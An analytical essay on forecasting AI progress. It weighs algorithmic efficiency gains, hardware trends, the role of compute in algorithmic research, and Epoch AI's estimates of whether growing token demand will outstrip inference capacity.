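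Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues cite a gain of about threefold a year for training and estimated the gain for inference themselves. They compared the current prices of open models released at different times. Providers run all of these models on today's hardware, so better chips cannot explain why newer models of equal quality are cheaper. Many firms can offer the same open model, which should also keep profit margins low. Prices fell about 12-fold a year when the researchers grouped models by benchmark score, and three- to fourfold a year when they used a regression. They settled on a gain of 3- to 10-fold a year. Prices of proprietary models fell much faster, which the researchers attribute largely to competition.

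In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, on combinations of model designs and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

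If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold. GPU improvement of 36 to 62 per cent a year then accounts for

ln 1.36 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.11 to ln 1.62 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.18

of the growth on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who used only the GPU trend would miss more than four-fifths of it.

Longer answers add to capability but do not count towards training compute. DeepSeek made the reasoning model R1 from V3 with about 18 per cent more training compute. According to the METR measurements in Epoch AI's data, V3 completes 18-minute tasks half the time and R1 completes 27-minute tasks half the time, an increase in task length of 46 per cent. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, 18 per cent more training compute with fixed algorithms would increase task length by only 8 per cent. The intervals around both measurements are wide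 and overlap, so this comparison is only an illustration. R1 also uses more computing power to answer each question, which a forecast of training compute leaves out.

### Whether better algorithms need more chips

Defenders of hardware-based forecasts reply that researchers discover algorithmic improvements by running experiments, so this progress also depends on computing power. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, rely on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows almost in proportion to experimental compute.

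Patel and Han's work lends this some support. Their designs brought only a 3.7-fold gain on small models, but they argue that design research mattered mainly because it made much larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. If so, part of what others count as algorithmic progress helps only developers with enough chips to use it. Patel and Han also cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find better data by training models on different collections and comparing the results, and each of these comparisons takes computing power.

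The best evidence on the other side is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed, mostly because of AI labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would require. If effective compute grows twice as fast while training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must supply the whole difference. With the fivefold and threefold rates above, algorithms would have to improve

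(2 × ln 15 − ln 5) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.5

times as fast as before. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3. In her simple model, research labour and experimental compute matter equally, so with fixed compute the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. A pace two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so she puts the increase needed today at around tenfold, close to the 12-fold that Anthropic's staff informally report.

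Compute still limits progress in this model. Ten times as much labour speeds up discovery 3.2-fold, or tenfold if compute also increases ten times. But extra AI labour could not have doubled Anthropic's progress if experiments had been the only bottleneck.

How much weight this deserves depends on METR's explanation of the speed-up, and most of the evidence for that explanation is secret. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's compute spending has also been growing fourfold a year, so its researchers did not have a fixed supply of compute. On balance, the evidence supports treating compute as one of two important inputs to algorithmic progress. Slower chip growth would therefore probably reduce algorithmic progress, but less than proportionally.

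### Demand for tokens

Chips that serve users are not available for training or experiments. In its May 2026 article on a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI compared growth in inference capacity with growth in demand for tokens. Capacity for a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while token traffic had grown about tenfold in a year, both at Google and, by one estimate, across all providers.

Epoch AI estimated demand by looking at heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or around a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers reportedly may spend $300 a day, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI applied both rates to the roughly 14 million programmers who use AI daily. The supply figures cover the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

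| Supply or demand | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Demand: all Google products | about 130 million |
| Demand: programmers, at Meta's rate | 200 million |
| Demand: programmers, at Apple's limit | 4 billion |
| Supply: prompts of 128,000 tokens | 500 million |
| Supply: prompts of 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| Supply: prompts of 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |

With prompts of 25,000 tokens, typical for coding agents, supply is between 1.5 and 30 times the programmers' demand. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, that ratio falls by a factor of 2.9 a year, and demand would overtake supply after between five months and a little over three years.

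The range is wide because the inputs are rough estimates. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind today's tokens are, and a small model uses much less computing power per token than a large one. If inference for a given quality becomes at least three times as efficient each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, that alone would roughly offset the faster growth in demand, unless users kept moving to larger models. Capacity for agent workloads also grew 4.6-fold in a year on Epoch AI's newer index, which is faster than Epoch AI assumed in May.

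Even so, there are signs of scarcity. Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak hours. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC's customers want more chips even after the company announced up to $56 billion of investment for 2026. Epoch AI expects prices for the largest models to rise and ordinary users to move to smaller models that keep improving.

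A forecast of training compute can be wrong if it assumes that training's share of the chips stays constant. Suppose that a developer splits 100 units of computing power evenly between training and serving users, and that its total grows 3.4-fold in a year. With a constant share, training gets 170 units. If serving users takes five times as much computing power, only 90 units are left for training, which grows 1.8-fold instead of 3.4-fold. These growth rates could not continue for a second year, because serving users would then need 1,250 units and the developer would have only 1,156. It would have to raise prices, serve smaller models or use the extra revenue to buy more chips.
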